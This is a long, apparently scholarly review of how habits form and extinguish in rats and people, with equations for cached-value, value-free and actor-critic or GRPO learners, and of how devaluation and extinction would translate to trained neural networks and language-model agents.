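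In *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*, Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues (2025) extinguished the second response in a chain and then measured the first. A goal-directed animal should make the first response less often, because it now leads only to a response that earns nothing. Rats did this after moderate training but not after extended training, which suggests that extended training had made the first response a habit.

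The experimenters then tried the same approach with people. In one experiment, participants learned three chains, and the experimenters extinguished the second response in one of them. Participants made the first response of that chain less often, and extended training did not weaken this effect. In another experiment, which used only one chain, people kept making the first response after extended training even though the second no longer earned anything.

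The difference between the experiments fits the finding that rats with two levers and two foods tend to stay goal-directed, although Thrailkill and colleagues' results don't show why a single chain should favor habits. Their method is promising because it produced a training effect in both rats and people. But like the devaluation test, it treats behavior as a habit when that behavior doesn't change.

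A goal-directed process could also explain why animals continue making the first response. In Steinfeld, Alcalá and colleagues' *Renewal in a heterogeneous behavior chain* (2019), rats stopped making the second response when it no longer earned a reward outside the chain, but started again when they could perform it within the chain. Extinguishing the first response prevented this recovery, which suggests that the first response is part of the setting for the second. An animal might therefore have learned that the second response fails on its own but still expect it to work after the first. This could explain the new results only if the expectation grew stronger with extended training.

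Even if the first response was a habit, the experiment doesn't show that it resisted extinction. The participants had learned that the second response no longer earned anything, but the experimenters had not extinguished the first response. For the first response, the treatment resembles devaluation, because the opportunity it produced had become worthless. Thrailkill and colleagues make the same comparison. To extinguish the first response directly, the experimenters would have had to let people make it repeatedly and learn that it no longer produced anything.

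### Comparing habits and conditioned reinforcers under the same treatment

The table of habits and conditioned reinforcers in the first section has two empty cells. The evidence on extinguishing habits and on devaluing the food paired with a conditioned reinforcer can now fill them, at least provisionally.

| | Outcome loses its worth (devaluation) | Reward stops (extinction) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrained response | Often continues during a short test, but can become sensitive again after unexpected food or a change of setting | Declines, with little evidence that it lasts longer than a goal-directed action |
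| Conditioned reinforcer | Can still reinforce a new response, although the experiments are small and cues tied to one particular food may lose their power | Usually declines, although some cues associated with drugs last much longer |

The usual comparison tests an overtrained response after devaluation but a conditioned reinforcer after extinction. Habits and conditioned reinforcers behave much more alike under the same test. Both can persist after devaluation, and both usually decline when reward stops.

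The table cannot show which of the two declines more slowly, because experimenters measure them differently. A fair test of durability would have to account for that difference, how much training each had received, and how often the animal had encountered each without reward.

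## What a habit stores: a remembered value or a bare response tendency

When an overtrained rat sees the lever and presses it, the rat may be relying on a stored estimate of how much reward pressing has produced. Or it may have pressed so often in that chamber that the lever now triggers a press without any estimate of reward. Either kind of habit would keep the rat pressing after the reward was devalued. But unrewarded presses lower a stored estimate of reward, whereas they can strengthen a tendency that comes from repetition.

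### Computing an act's value or remembering it

The standard model with stored estimates comes from Daw and colleagues, who treat the rat's task as a small tree of situations. Pressing the lever delivers a pellet to the food tray, and the rat must then go to the tray to get it. If the rat goes to the tray without pressing, or presses again instead of collecting the pellet, it gets nothing.

Model-based control means working out what an act is worth from a model of what it leads to. For a rat in situation s that is considering act a, the calculation is

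Q(s, a) = the sum, over every possible next situation s′, of T(s, a, s′) × (value of the best act in s′)

T(s, a, s′) is the estimated probability that act a in state s leads to state s′, and R is the worth of the outcome at the end of each branch of the tree. If pressing always delivers a pellet, collecting it always succeeds, and the pellet is worth 1, then pressing is worth 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Once the rat learns that the pellets make it ill, R drops to 0, and the next calculation gives pressing a value of 0 without the rat having to press the lever again.

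Under model-free control, the rat skips the calculation. It stores one number for pressing and another for going to the tray, and compares them when it chooses. These numbers are the cached values introduced in the first section. Changing what pellets are worth cannot alter them directly.

The table shows both systems during a devaluation test. Every value starts at 1, the experimenters reduce the pellet's value to 0 for one group, and pressing then delivers no pellets. The learning rate is 0.1, and for simplicity the model-based system uses the same rate to revise its estimate of whether pressing delivers food.

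| Unrewarded presses | Cached value, control rats | Cached value, devalued rats | Model-based value, control rats | Model-based value, devalued rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

The two groups differ from the first press under model-based control and never differ under model-free control, though the cached value still falls. *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* (Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues, 2017) explains that a model-free animal responds less during the test only because its responses go unrewarded.

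If pressing delivered the spoiled pellets again, its cached value would also fall, but with a delay. Model-free learning updates the value of an early step from the stored value of the next. The first worthless pellet therefore lowers the value of going to the tray from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the value of pressing at 1. After ten pellets, going to the tray is worth 0.35 and pressing 0.74. Steinfeld's overtrained rats pressed normally for the first minute of the reacquisition test and then far less, which is consistent with this gradual learning.

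### Why the less flexible system would take over

Daw and colleagues propose that each system tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and that the system with the more certain estimate controls the choice. The model-based system learns more from each experience, because a single pellet immediately changes its estimates for every step that leads there. Its estimates are therefore more certain early in training. However, searching the tree is demanding, and the model adds some error for each step of the search but none for looking up a cached value. With enough training, the cached value of a lever press becomes more certain than the calculated one.

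In the simulations, the model-based system keeps control of going to the tray because that response is only one step from the food, so the calculation stays reliable. It also keeps control when there are two responses and two foods, because the rat's experience is then spread over more acts and the cached values remain uncertain. This may explain why Colwill and Rescorla's heavily trained rats stayed goal-directed.

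Based on the model, Daw and colleagues also suggest that tasting a devalued food makes the model-based system more certain of a value it has already estimated, which lets that system regain control from the cache. The usual view of incentive learning is that tasting teaches the rat the food's new value. If Daw and colleagues are right, rats should no longer need to taste the food again once the caching system is disabled, which the usual view does not predict.

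Unexpected changes should also favor model-based control, because they make past experience less relevant and cached values require more experience than a model does. This might help explain why unexpected food restored sensitivity to devaluation in Bouton's laboratory. But the rats received some of that food in their home cages, so the explanation works only if they took it as a sign that conditions at the lever had changed.

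Cached values may also matter to rats that are not acting from habit. A rat could work out that a new lever produces a tone and then look up the tone's cached value, without calculating what the tone leads to. Daw and colleagues suggest that this mixture explains why animals learn a new response to get a cue even after the food paired with it has been devalued.

### A habit with no reward in it

In addition to his theory of reward, Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of exercise", that animals tend to repeat what they have done before. Elliot Ludvig told The Brown Daily Herald that he hadn't heard of this law until after he finished his PhD in psychology (*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019). He, Kevin Miller and Amitai Shenhav modeled the law mathematically in *Habits without values*.

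Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, sets out the equations in a slightly simplified form. Each act has a habit strength H, which changes after every choice:

H(t+1) = H(t) + αₕ(a(t) − H(t))

Here a(t) is 1 for the act the animal has just taken and 0 for every other act, and αₕ is a learning rate. The strength of the act taken moves toward 1, and the strengths of the others move toward 0. If the strength of pressing starts at 0 and αₕ is 0.1, ten presses in a row raise it to 0.65 and twenty raise it to 0.88, whether or not the presses earn food.

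A separate goal-directed controller learns how much reward each act brings. In the original version, it tracks different kinds of reward separately, so it can respond when the animal's need for one of them changes. An arbiter then combines the two controllers into an overall drive D toward each act:

D = w × βₕ × H + (1 − w) × β_g × Q

Q is the value that the goal-directed controller assigns to the act, w is the weight on habit, and the constants βₕ and β_g set how strongly each controller pulls. Acts with more drive are more likely. For two acts, the probability of pressing is

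P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(D(wait) − D(press)))

The weight on habit depends on two quantities:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(w_g × g − wₕ × h − w₀))

The quantity h measures how much the habit strengths of the acts differ, so it is large when one act dominates. The quantity g measures how much the expected reward varies across the acts the animal takes. The remaining terms are constants.

Suppose pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. An animal that does each half the time has a g of 0.5. If it presses 93 percent of the time, g falls to about 0.25, although the rewards have not changed. As behavior becomes more uniform, g falls and h rises, and both changes shift control toward habit. Dickinson's account also links steady responding to habits, but the value-free model adds a process in which repetition strengthens the response itself.

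An example with two animals shows what this implies for devaluation. Both have the constants βₕ = β_g = 3, w_g = wₕ = 5 and w₀ = 0, chosen only for illustration. One has trained briefly and has no habit yet. The other has trained until its habit strengths match how often it presses and waits.

| | Weight on habit | Pressing before devaluation | Pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief training | 0.20 | 92% | 50% |
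| Long training | 0.86 | 93% | 92% |

After brief training, devaluation leaves the animal with no reason to prefer pressing to waiting, but after long training it hardly changes the animal's behavior. The published simulations show the same pattern. *Habits without values* reports that the model also reproduces insensitivity to contingency degradation and the effect of reward schedules on how quickly habits form.

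In this example, the long-trained animal keeps pressing even though it earns nothing of value. Its habit strength gradually comes to match how often it now presses, and pressing settles at about 91 percent because each press maintains the habit that causes the next. Whether a value-free habit sustains itself without reward in this way depends on the model's constants. If βₕ is 2 instead of 3, habit strength produces slightly less pressing than is needed to maintain it, and pressing drifts down toward 50 percent.

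### Acts joined into sequences

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine propose that practice joins separate acts into a sequence, which the animal then chooses as a unit. Early in training, a rat evaluates pressing the lever and going to the tray one at a time. Later, it runs through the whole sequence without evaluating each step. Most theories instead have goal-directed and habitual control competing for each response, as *Hierarchical Action Control* notes.

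A step inside a sequence can therefore persist after it has become useless, as long as the animal keeps starting the sequence. Pauli and colleagues describe models of this kind in which the animal breaks up the sequence and reevaluates its parts once the sequence no longer leads to the goal. In these models, the habit would last only until the animal noticed the failure.

It is harder to explain why an overtrained rat starts pressing at all for food it dislikes. If the rat chooses the sequence by calculating what the food is worth, it should start less often after devaluation. If it doesn't, either the press must come in the middle of a longer sequence that the rat starts for another reason, or the rat must rely on a stored value for the whole sequence. In the second case, the sequence would persist after devaluation just as any act with a stored value would.

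### Where the models disagree

The models make different predictions about an act that has stopped paying:

| | Outcome devalued away from the lever | Unrewarded presses |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based value | Falls at once | Falls as the animal learns that food no longer follows |
| Cached value | Does not change | Falls with each press |
| Value-free habit strength | Does not change | Rises with each press, and falls when the animal does something else |

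A habit based on a cached value can persist after its outcome has lost its worth, but only while the cached value lasts. Only a habit that stores no value could persist after both are gone. Devaluation tests cannot distinguish between these two accounts. Experiments in which silencing part of the brain restored sensitivity to devaluation cannot do so either, because both accounts include a separate goal-directed system that could take over when the habit system is silenced.

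Procedures that change what a response produces are more informative. In the omission test with head-fixed mice, for example, pressing delayed the Ensure. If the cached value of pressing starts at 1, the value of waiting starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, then waiting is worth slightly more than pressing after seven unrewarded presses and seven rewarded waits. A mouse that relied on cached values should soon have stopped pressing, but the overtrained mice continued even though it delayed their reward. Pauli and colleagues consider omission and contingency degradation the main difficulties for model-free accounts of habit.

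The first of the two remedies they suggest is that learning slows down after long experience of a stable situation. At a learning rate of 0.01, waiting would overtake pressing only after 69 trials of each. But slower learning should also make overtrained responses slower to extinguish, and Bouton found little evidence that they are. The theory could avoid this prediction if the surprise of receiving no food sped learning up again, but the surprise of omission might then speed it up too.

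The other remedy is to combine learning from reward with learning from repetition. Once food is fully predictable, it produces no reward prediction error to learn from, but each repetition could still strengthen the response. Such a habit would lose some of its strength in extinction and keep whatever repetition could sustain. This seems plausible, but it makes the disagreement harder to settle, because almost any rate of decline would fit some mixture.

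In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also use evidence from the brain to argue that cached values may be part of goal-directed control instead of the basis of habit. Damage to different brain regions can disrupt habits and goal-directed actions fairly independently, but signals related to model-based and model-free learning largely overlap, mostly in regions that support goal-directed behavior. Collingwood also cites work in which measures of model-free learning did not correlate with the strength of people's habits. These findings count against equating habits with cached values, but they don't show that habits contain no values.

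### A dopamine signal that tracks actions

The difference a(t) − H(t) in the equation for habit strength is an action prediction error. It is large when an animal does something it did not expect to do in that situation, and it shrinks as the response becomes routine. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report a dopamine signal in mice with these properties.

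Each mouse started a trial by poking its nose into a central port, which triggered a burst of overlapping tones. Whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high indicated which side had water. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and dipped without it. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and barely responded to reward.

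The signal shrank as the mice learned which sound went with which side, whereas a signal that only registered movement would not have changed. Changes in how fast or how sharply the mice turned did not account for most of the decline. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal grew again (p = 0.01 in six mice), although the movement was familiar. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect.

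The experimenters then triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice chose one side, and over the session the mice became biased toward that side. Stimulation did not make them more likely to choose it on the same trial, so the dopamine apparently strengthened the response instead of triggering it. Stimulation when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received stimulation, which suggests that it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

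In a computer simulation of the task, a value-free controller alone learned nothing, because it began by choosing at random and kept repeating those choices. It sped up learning when combined with a controller that learned from reward. The mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing output cells in the tail had little effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 percent of the time. Miller and colleagues describe the same process as the goal-directed system "passing on" behavior to the habit system. "Value-free" therefore describes only how the habit system learns, since the animal usually began repeating the act because it was rewarded.

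These results are good evidence that the brain has the kind of teaching signal a value-free habit would need. They are weaker evidence that habits which persist after the outcome is devalued are value-free, because none comes from a devaluation test and habitual lever pressing has mostly been linked to the dorsolateral striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine there may also signal action prediction errors, but they recorded responses to reward in the rear part of that region.

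They also left out eight mice because their recordings showed responses to reward, which earlier work had not found in the tail. The team examined the brains of six of them to confirm that the recording fibers had missed the target. Even so, the mice were selected partly for not responding to reward, which makes it less surprising that the remaining mice did not respond to it.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum may also have more than one function. Other laboratories have found that it responds to threats. Greenstreet and colleagues, who saw this in some of their own mice, suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals. Elsewhere in the striatum, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues that had never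 come with reward. So a dopamine signal that is unrelated to reward isn't necessarily involved in habit.

Collingwood fitted several models to the recordings from the tail and found that action prediction errors described them better than reward prediction errors did. This supports the original interpretation but is not an independent test, because it uses the same recordings. Collingwood also analyzed an experiment in which people responded under time pressure. A model in which habits grew from action prediction errors best described most participants.

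### Why a value-free habit would extinguish

Overtrained rats do stop pressing when pressing no longer produces food. The cached-value model explains this directly. In the value-free model, each unrewarded press strengthens the habit, so the habit can weaken only after something else interrupts the pressing.

In University of Warwick's *Train the brain* (2019), the model's creators say that the desire for the best outcome can supplant a habit in some situations. In their model, this is the role of the goal-directed controller. Miller and colleagues show how this might work in a simulation with two acts. For the first 1,000 trials, act A earned a reward half the time and act B earned nothing, and then the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed controller soon learned that B was better, but the habit system continued to favor A. An arbiter that compared rates of reward, as in an earlier version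 of the model, then gave the goal-directed controller more weight. The habit shifted to B only after the simulated animal had begun to choose B consistently, long after the swap.

In that simulation, the animal had a more rewarding alternative. Extinction removes a reward without necessarily providing another. When neither pressing nor waiting earns anything, the expected rewards no longer differ, so in the later version of the model g falls to 0 and the arbiter puts more weight on habit. That is why pressing continued at about 91 percent in the worked example.

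A better alternative can break the habit. If waiting in the example becomes worth 1, as much as pressing used to be worth, pressing drops to about 70 percent before the habit strengths have changed. Each wait then weakens the habit, and pressing collapses. If waiting is worth only 0.2, pressing settles at around 89 percent. A real rat in extinction can explore, groom or rest, and pressing takes effort, so the model can explain extinction if these alternatives are attractive enough. Pauli and colleagues describe another possibility, that the animal infers the situation has changed and stops applying what it learned before. This would also explain why responding returns so quickly when food returns.

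These answers show that a value-free habit can extinguish, but suggest that it should do so slowly. Collingwood states that habits take much longer to extinguish than goal-directed actions. Bouton's review found little sign of this, and a large difference should have shown up even in imperfect comparisons.

Repetition alone also seems insufficient to produce a habit. Extra pressing did not cause the insensitivity in the 1995 experiment by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues. Thrailkill and Bouton's rats pressed rapidly during their tones for 66 sessions but stayed goal-directed when only some of the tones brought food. The model does not obviously predict this result, because less food makes pressing less valuable, which lowers g and should favor habit. The cached-value model does not readily explain it either, since a value can become certain even if reward follows only half the time.

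Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence from primates that associations between stimuli and actions can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. This persistence alone does not show that the animals stored a bare response tendency, because a cached value would also survive 100 days if they did not perform the act. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often the animals responded without reward during that time.

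Fujimaki's experiment on resurgence may offer a better clue. After learning to press a second lever, overtrained rats returned to the first, but no longer out of habit. The value-free model would predict this if pressing the second lever had weakened the habit of pressing the first. A cached value would have fallen only with unrewarded presses on the first lever, so counting those presses would help separate the two explanations. A weaker habit in rats that had barely touched the first lever would be hard to attribute to a cached value.

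## What devaluation and extinction correspond to in a trained network

Unlike a rat, which keeps learning during a test, a neural network learns only while it is being trained. The effect of stopping a heuristic's reward therefore depends on whether training continues and on the rule that adjusts the weights.

### Translating the two operations

In a network, extinction means further training with the reward withheld. The network faces the same situations, but the program that scores its actions now always returns zero, and the training algorithm keeps adjusting the weights.

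Devaluation means changing what an outcome is worth without retraining the act that produces it, and then testing without feedback. This is harder to apply to a network, because a network doesn't consume its reward. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, and many networks never receive it as an input. If a programmer sets that number to zero and runs no further training, nothing that the network stores or receives has changed, so it will behave as before. This wouldn't show that the network had a habit, because even a rat without a habit would keep pressing the lever if the experimenters spoiled its pellets without letting it taste them.

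The experimenter therefore needs a way to convey the new value to the network, and some networks have a goal input that can do this. Suppose a simulated robot has learned to fetch the fruit specified by its goal input, turning left for apples and right for pears. If the experimenter changes the input from apple to pear and the robot still turns left, its turning has become insensitive to the goal. But a robot trained only with the input set to apple may never have learned to use the input, and the test would then be invalid, as it would be for a rat that never acquired the aversion.

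An experimenter can tell a language-model agent, which uses a language model to choose actions such as running code, that a result no longer counts. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) outlines such a test. One copy of an agent trains briefly on responses that earn rewards, and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. Both copies then take a test without feedback. The experimenter also checks whether they can still report which response earns which outcome, since an agent that had never learned this might look habitual.

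Starting from identical copies removes the individual differences that make small rat experiments noisy. Both ways of devaluing the outcome have drawbacks, however. If the separate phase involves training, it can change weights that also produce the original act, and so retrain the act by accident. Telling the agent that the outcome has lost its value doesn't change the weights, but a language model has been trained on texts about habits and may reproduce the pattern they describe. Schulz and Scheuber suggest a control in which an untrained copy is given a description of the training history. If that copy behaves like the trained one, the result doesn't show that training produced a habit.

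To block feedback during the test, the experimenter also has to keep the weights fixed and keep the results of the agent's actions out of the text it reads. A language model can respond to a run of failures in that text without any change in its weights.

### What happens when the weights are fixed

Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. Extinction cannot occur during that time, because no training algorithm is running to update the weights when reward stops. A heuristic that repeatedly fails in use remains stored exactly as it was when training ended. Changing an outcome's value doesn't alter the weights either.

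Behavior can still change, because a language model's reply depends on its context (the text it is given) as well as its weights. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method of putting messages about reward into the prompt. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, accurate messages led to better answers than spurious ones. Even with spurious messages, the model did better than it did without the method, perhaps because telling a model that it is wrong makes it reconsider questions it usually fails. Some of the benefit may therefore come from being told to reconsider rather than from information about reward.

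Changes of this kind last only as long as the text. Schulz and Scheuber point out that starting a new conversation clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. An agent that saves notes to a file and reads them at the start of each session may continue to avoid a failed heuristic, but it would return to the heuristic if the file were deleted.

### Withheld reward when the learner stores values

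If training continues, the effect of withholding reward depends on what the learner stores. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish value-based methods, which store an estimate of each act's value and derive a policy from those estimates as needed, from policy-gradient methods, which store the policy itself. Policy-gradient methods use value estimates to update the policy, but not to choose an act.

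Take a value learner with two acts, pressing and waiting. It chooses between them according to

P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(press) − Q(wait))))

Q is the stored value of an action, and β sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Suppose that pressing has earned a reward of 1 and waiting has earned 0, that β is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, and that the reward then stops.

| Unrewarded presses | Stored value of pressing | Probability of pressing |
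|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 65% |
| 40 | 0.01 | 52% |

The learner loses its preference for pressing and becomes indifferent, but it does not stop pressing altogether. Overtraining would barely slow this decline, as with the stored value of a cue.

The result also depends on how the learner turns values into choices. Under this rule the value of pressing approaches zero without reaching it, so a learner that always chose the action with the higher value would keep pressing until pressing brought some penalty or waiting brought some reward.

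### Withheld reward when the learner stores a policy

An actor-critic learner has two parts. The critic stores an estimate V of the reward to expect in a situation, and updates it with the error-correction rule from the first section. The actor stores the policy. With two acts, the policy needs only one number, the preference θ for pressing over waiting:

p = P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

After each trial, the actor changes θ according to whether the reward R was better or worse than the critic's estimate. With η as the actor's learning rate, the changes are

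after a press: η × (R − V) × (1 − p)

after a wait: −η × (R − V) × p

Suppose the learner presses 90 percent of the time, V is 0.9 and η is 0.1. When reward stops, R is 0 whatever the learner does. Each press then lowers θ by 0.009. Each wait raises θ by 0.081, because waiting also brings less reward than the critic predicted, so the update makes waiting less likely. In ten typical trials, nine presses lower θ by a total of 0.081 and one wait raises it by 0.081, leaving the preference unchanged.

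The same cancellation occurs at any value of p:

expected change in θ = p × (−ηV(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × (ηVp) = 0

As the critic's estimate falls toward zero, the individual updates shrink too, and the actor roughly keeps its preference. Chance can move that preference a little, since ten trials won't always contain exactly nine presses. If the critic's learning rate is 0.1, the total drift has a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a preference of 2.2, which would leave the probability of pressing at around 89 to 91 percent.

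The expected change is also zero if both acts keep bringing the same reward, as when food arrives regardless of what the learner does. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that the expected update is zero for a policy that chooses only among equally rewarded acts, even if an act it never tries would bring more reward.

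### When the old act becomes worse than the alternative

In practice, a heuristic often stops serving the rewarded end because something else now works better. The expected update is then no longer zero:

expected change in θ = η × p(1 − p) × (reward for pressing − reward for waiting)

Once pressing earns less reward than waiting, θ falls, but the factor p(1 − p) makes it fall slowly when the learner almost always presses. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, about 25 times smaller. The fall is slow because a learner that rarely waits has few chances to discover that waiting is better, and each press changes its preference very little.

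The table shows how long the learner would take to lose its preference if the reward for pressing were 1 lower than the reward for waiting and η were 0.1. The figures are calculated from the expected update and don't include random variation.

| Initial probability of pressing | p(1 − p) at the start | Trials until pressing falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | about 130 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 1,080 |
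| 99.9% | 0.000999 | about 10,100 |

The same equation, with the sign reversed, governs the original training. If the difference in reward is the same size, a preference that started from indifference takes as long to undo as it took to build. Overtraining therefore makes the old act more persistent in this learner. By contrast, if each press began to give a reward of −1, a value learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would rate pressing below waiting after seven presses, whether it had trained for a hundred trials or ten thousand.

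*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that any nearly deterministic policy of this type has gradients close to zero. It also proves that, under certain conditions, following the exact gradient eventually leads to the best policy. But this can take a very long time. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a learner that started with a bad policy spent about eight million iterations near an inferior choice.

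Garg and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic learner on Mountain Car, a task in which it has to rock an underpowered car back and forth to get it up a hill. After 100,000 steps, halfway through training, they swapped the left and right actions. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the learner did not recover in the remaining 100,000 steps. Those settings were chosen for a task that didn't change, so the learner might have done better with others.

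### Methods that compare a group of answers

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no separate critic. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the model produces several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

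GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, and the usual convention sets every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a proof that such a group produces no reward-driven update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong. Complete extinction under GRPO therefore leaves the policy unchanged, without even the random drift of the actor-critic learner.

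Suppose a heuristic produces 99 percent of a model's answers, and the reward begins to favor the other 1 percent. About 92 percent of groups of eight will contain only the old answer, and the model learns nothing from them. But when a rare answer does appear, it gets a large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers in its group, so one correct answer among eight gets √7, or about 2.6, while each wrong answer gets about −0.4.

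Dividing by the standard deviation thus partly makes up for the rarity of the better answer. With groups of eight, the expected update is about 18 times smaller when the old answer has a probability of 99 percent than when it has a probability of 50 percent. This factor approaches 5 as the groups get very large. For the actor-critic learner, it is 25.

Some methods compare each reward with a fixed standard instead of the group's average. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), every answer in a group of failures receives an advantage of −1, which makes all of them less likely. This helps if the model has some chance of giving a better answer that wasn't in the group. If no possible answer earns reward, though, the updates again average out to zero, for the same reason as in the actor-critic learner. Unlike the actor-critic's updates, they don't shrink over time, because the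 fixed standard doesn't adjust to the loss of reward, so the preference can drift much further by chance.

Random rewards differ from no reward because they give the answers in a group different scores, even though neither depends on the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which random rewards raised a mathematics model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. Some suspect the model had seen the benchmark's problems before, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test.

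Chen and colleagues show that clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability, makes a policy more deterministic under random rewards. They argue that this alone doesn't explain the improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random updates can reinforce useful behavior that a model already produces. If either account is right, training with rewards that no longer depend on the act could sometimes strengthen an old heuristic.

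### Other terms in the training objective

The result that a stored preference survives extinction assumes that only reward drives the updates. Developers often add other terms to the updates, and these can weaken the preference even when every action receives the same reward.

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its choices more evenly. If τ is the size of the bonus, the expected change for two acts becomes

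η × p(1 − p) × (difference in reward − τθ)

During training, the bonus stops the preference from growing without limit. With a reward difference of 1 and τ at 0.2, θ settles at 5, and the learner presses 99.3 percent of the time. When reward stops, the bonus pulls θ back toward zero, which moves pressing toward 50 percent. The factor p(1 − p) still slows this decline, so with η at 0.1, pressing would take about 2,300 trials to fall to 60 percent.

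An entropy bonus may work less well in practice. It greatly sped up learning in the simulation that, without it, spent eight million iterations near an inferior choice. But Garg and colleagues found that it did not seem to help the standard learner on Mountain Car after the swap.

Developers of language models often use a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy. When there are two acts, the penalty replaces τθ in the expression above with a term proportional to θ minus the reference policy's preference. Once reward stops, the penalty gradually removes the heuristic if the reference is a copy of the model from before it acquired the heuristic, but preserves the heuristic if the reference contains it.

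Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at each update. If the network stored each preference as a separate weight, a decay of 0.1 percent per update would halve any preference in about 700 updates, even if the policy was nearly certain. In a real network, each weight contributes to many kinds of behavior, so rewards for other tasks may keep it large. For the same reason, training on other tasks can weaken or strengthen a heuristic while its own reward is absent, an effect that the equations for two acts leave out.

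All these terms act only during training. Once the weights are fixed, a value learner's estimates and an actor's preference are equally permanent.

### Where the comparison with rats breaks down

Overtrained rats gradually press a lever less once pressing stops producing food. A standard actor-critic learner does not show this continuing decline unless something other than the missing reward makes pressing worse than the alternatives or pushes the policy toward choosing all actions equally often. The decline of habits in rats is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a network's heuristics will do when they are no longer rewarded.

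Animals may also learn policies directly, so stored values may not explain the difference between rats and actors. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a policy-learning model fitted the behavior of nine mice better than a comparable value-learning model did. The mice were learning to collect a reward that followed a cue, so the result doesn't show how such a policy would extinguish.

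Effort could also explain why pressing stops, as it could for value-free habits. If pressing is tiring, even a standard actor-critic learner would eventually stop. But it would take far longer to stop after overtraining, and Bouton found little sign of such a delay in rats.

Rats may also stop relying on the habit when rewards change without warning. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), animals then seem to return to deliberate control until they have learned the new arrangement, after which their behavior becomes automatic again. A standard actor-critic learner can't switch in this way because it has no second controller.

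A different update rule could also make a network behave more like a rat. Garg and colleagues propose a rule that changes only the preference for the action just taken. When reward stops but the critic still predicts it, pressing and waiting each lose some strength every time the learner does them. Because the learner presses more often, pressing loses strength faster, and the policy moves toward choosing the two equally often. On Mountain Car, the policy became more varied soon after the experimenters swapped the actions, and the learner recovered.

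This effect lasts only while the critic's value estimate is too high. If pressing starts at 99 percent and the actor and critic both have a learning rate of 0.1, the critic adjusts so quickly that pressing falls only to about 97 percent. If the critic's learning rate is 0.01 instead, pressing falls to about 52 percent.

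## Evidence on persistent behavior in trained networks

Trained networks often continue behavior that no longer produces reward, but researchers have rarely used devaluation or extinction to study this. They usually change the network's environment without changing the outcome's value or the network's weights.

No published experiment appears to have tested a network with the full devaluation test for habits. As of November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber had not run the version they proposed, which the previous section described. They also set out three criteria for excess habit. The agent must ignore devaluation only after extended training, retain information about which response earns which outcome, and become sensitive to devaluation again when experimenters silence the pathway from cue to response. Testing the third criterion resembles silencing a rat's dorsolateral striatum, but it works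 only if experimenters can find a separate cue-to-response pathway in the network.

### Lowering the worth of a goal

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the closest equivalent to a devaluation test for reinforcement-learning agents, and Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues improved it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). The method draws on neuroscientists' tests of rodents and people. An agent first learns its way around a space with two goals, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The experimenters then cut the better goal's reward to 1. During this phase, the agent always starts close to that goal, in an area it cannot leave without ending the episode. It can learn that the goal is worth less, but it cannot practice reaching it from farther away. Finally, the experimenters freeze learning and test the agent from starting points all over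 the space.

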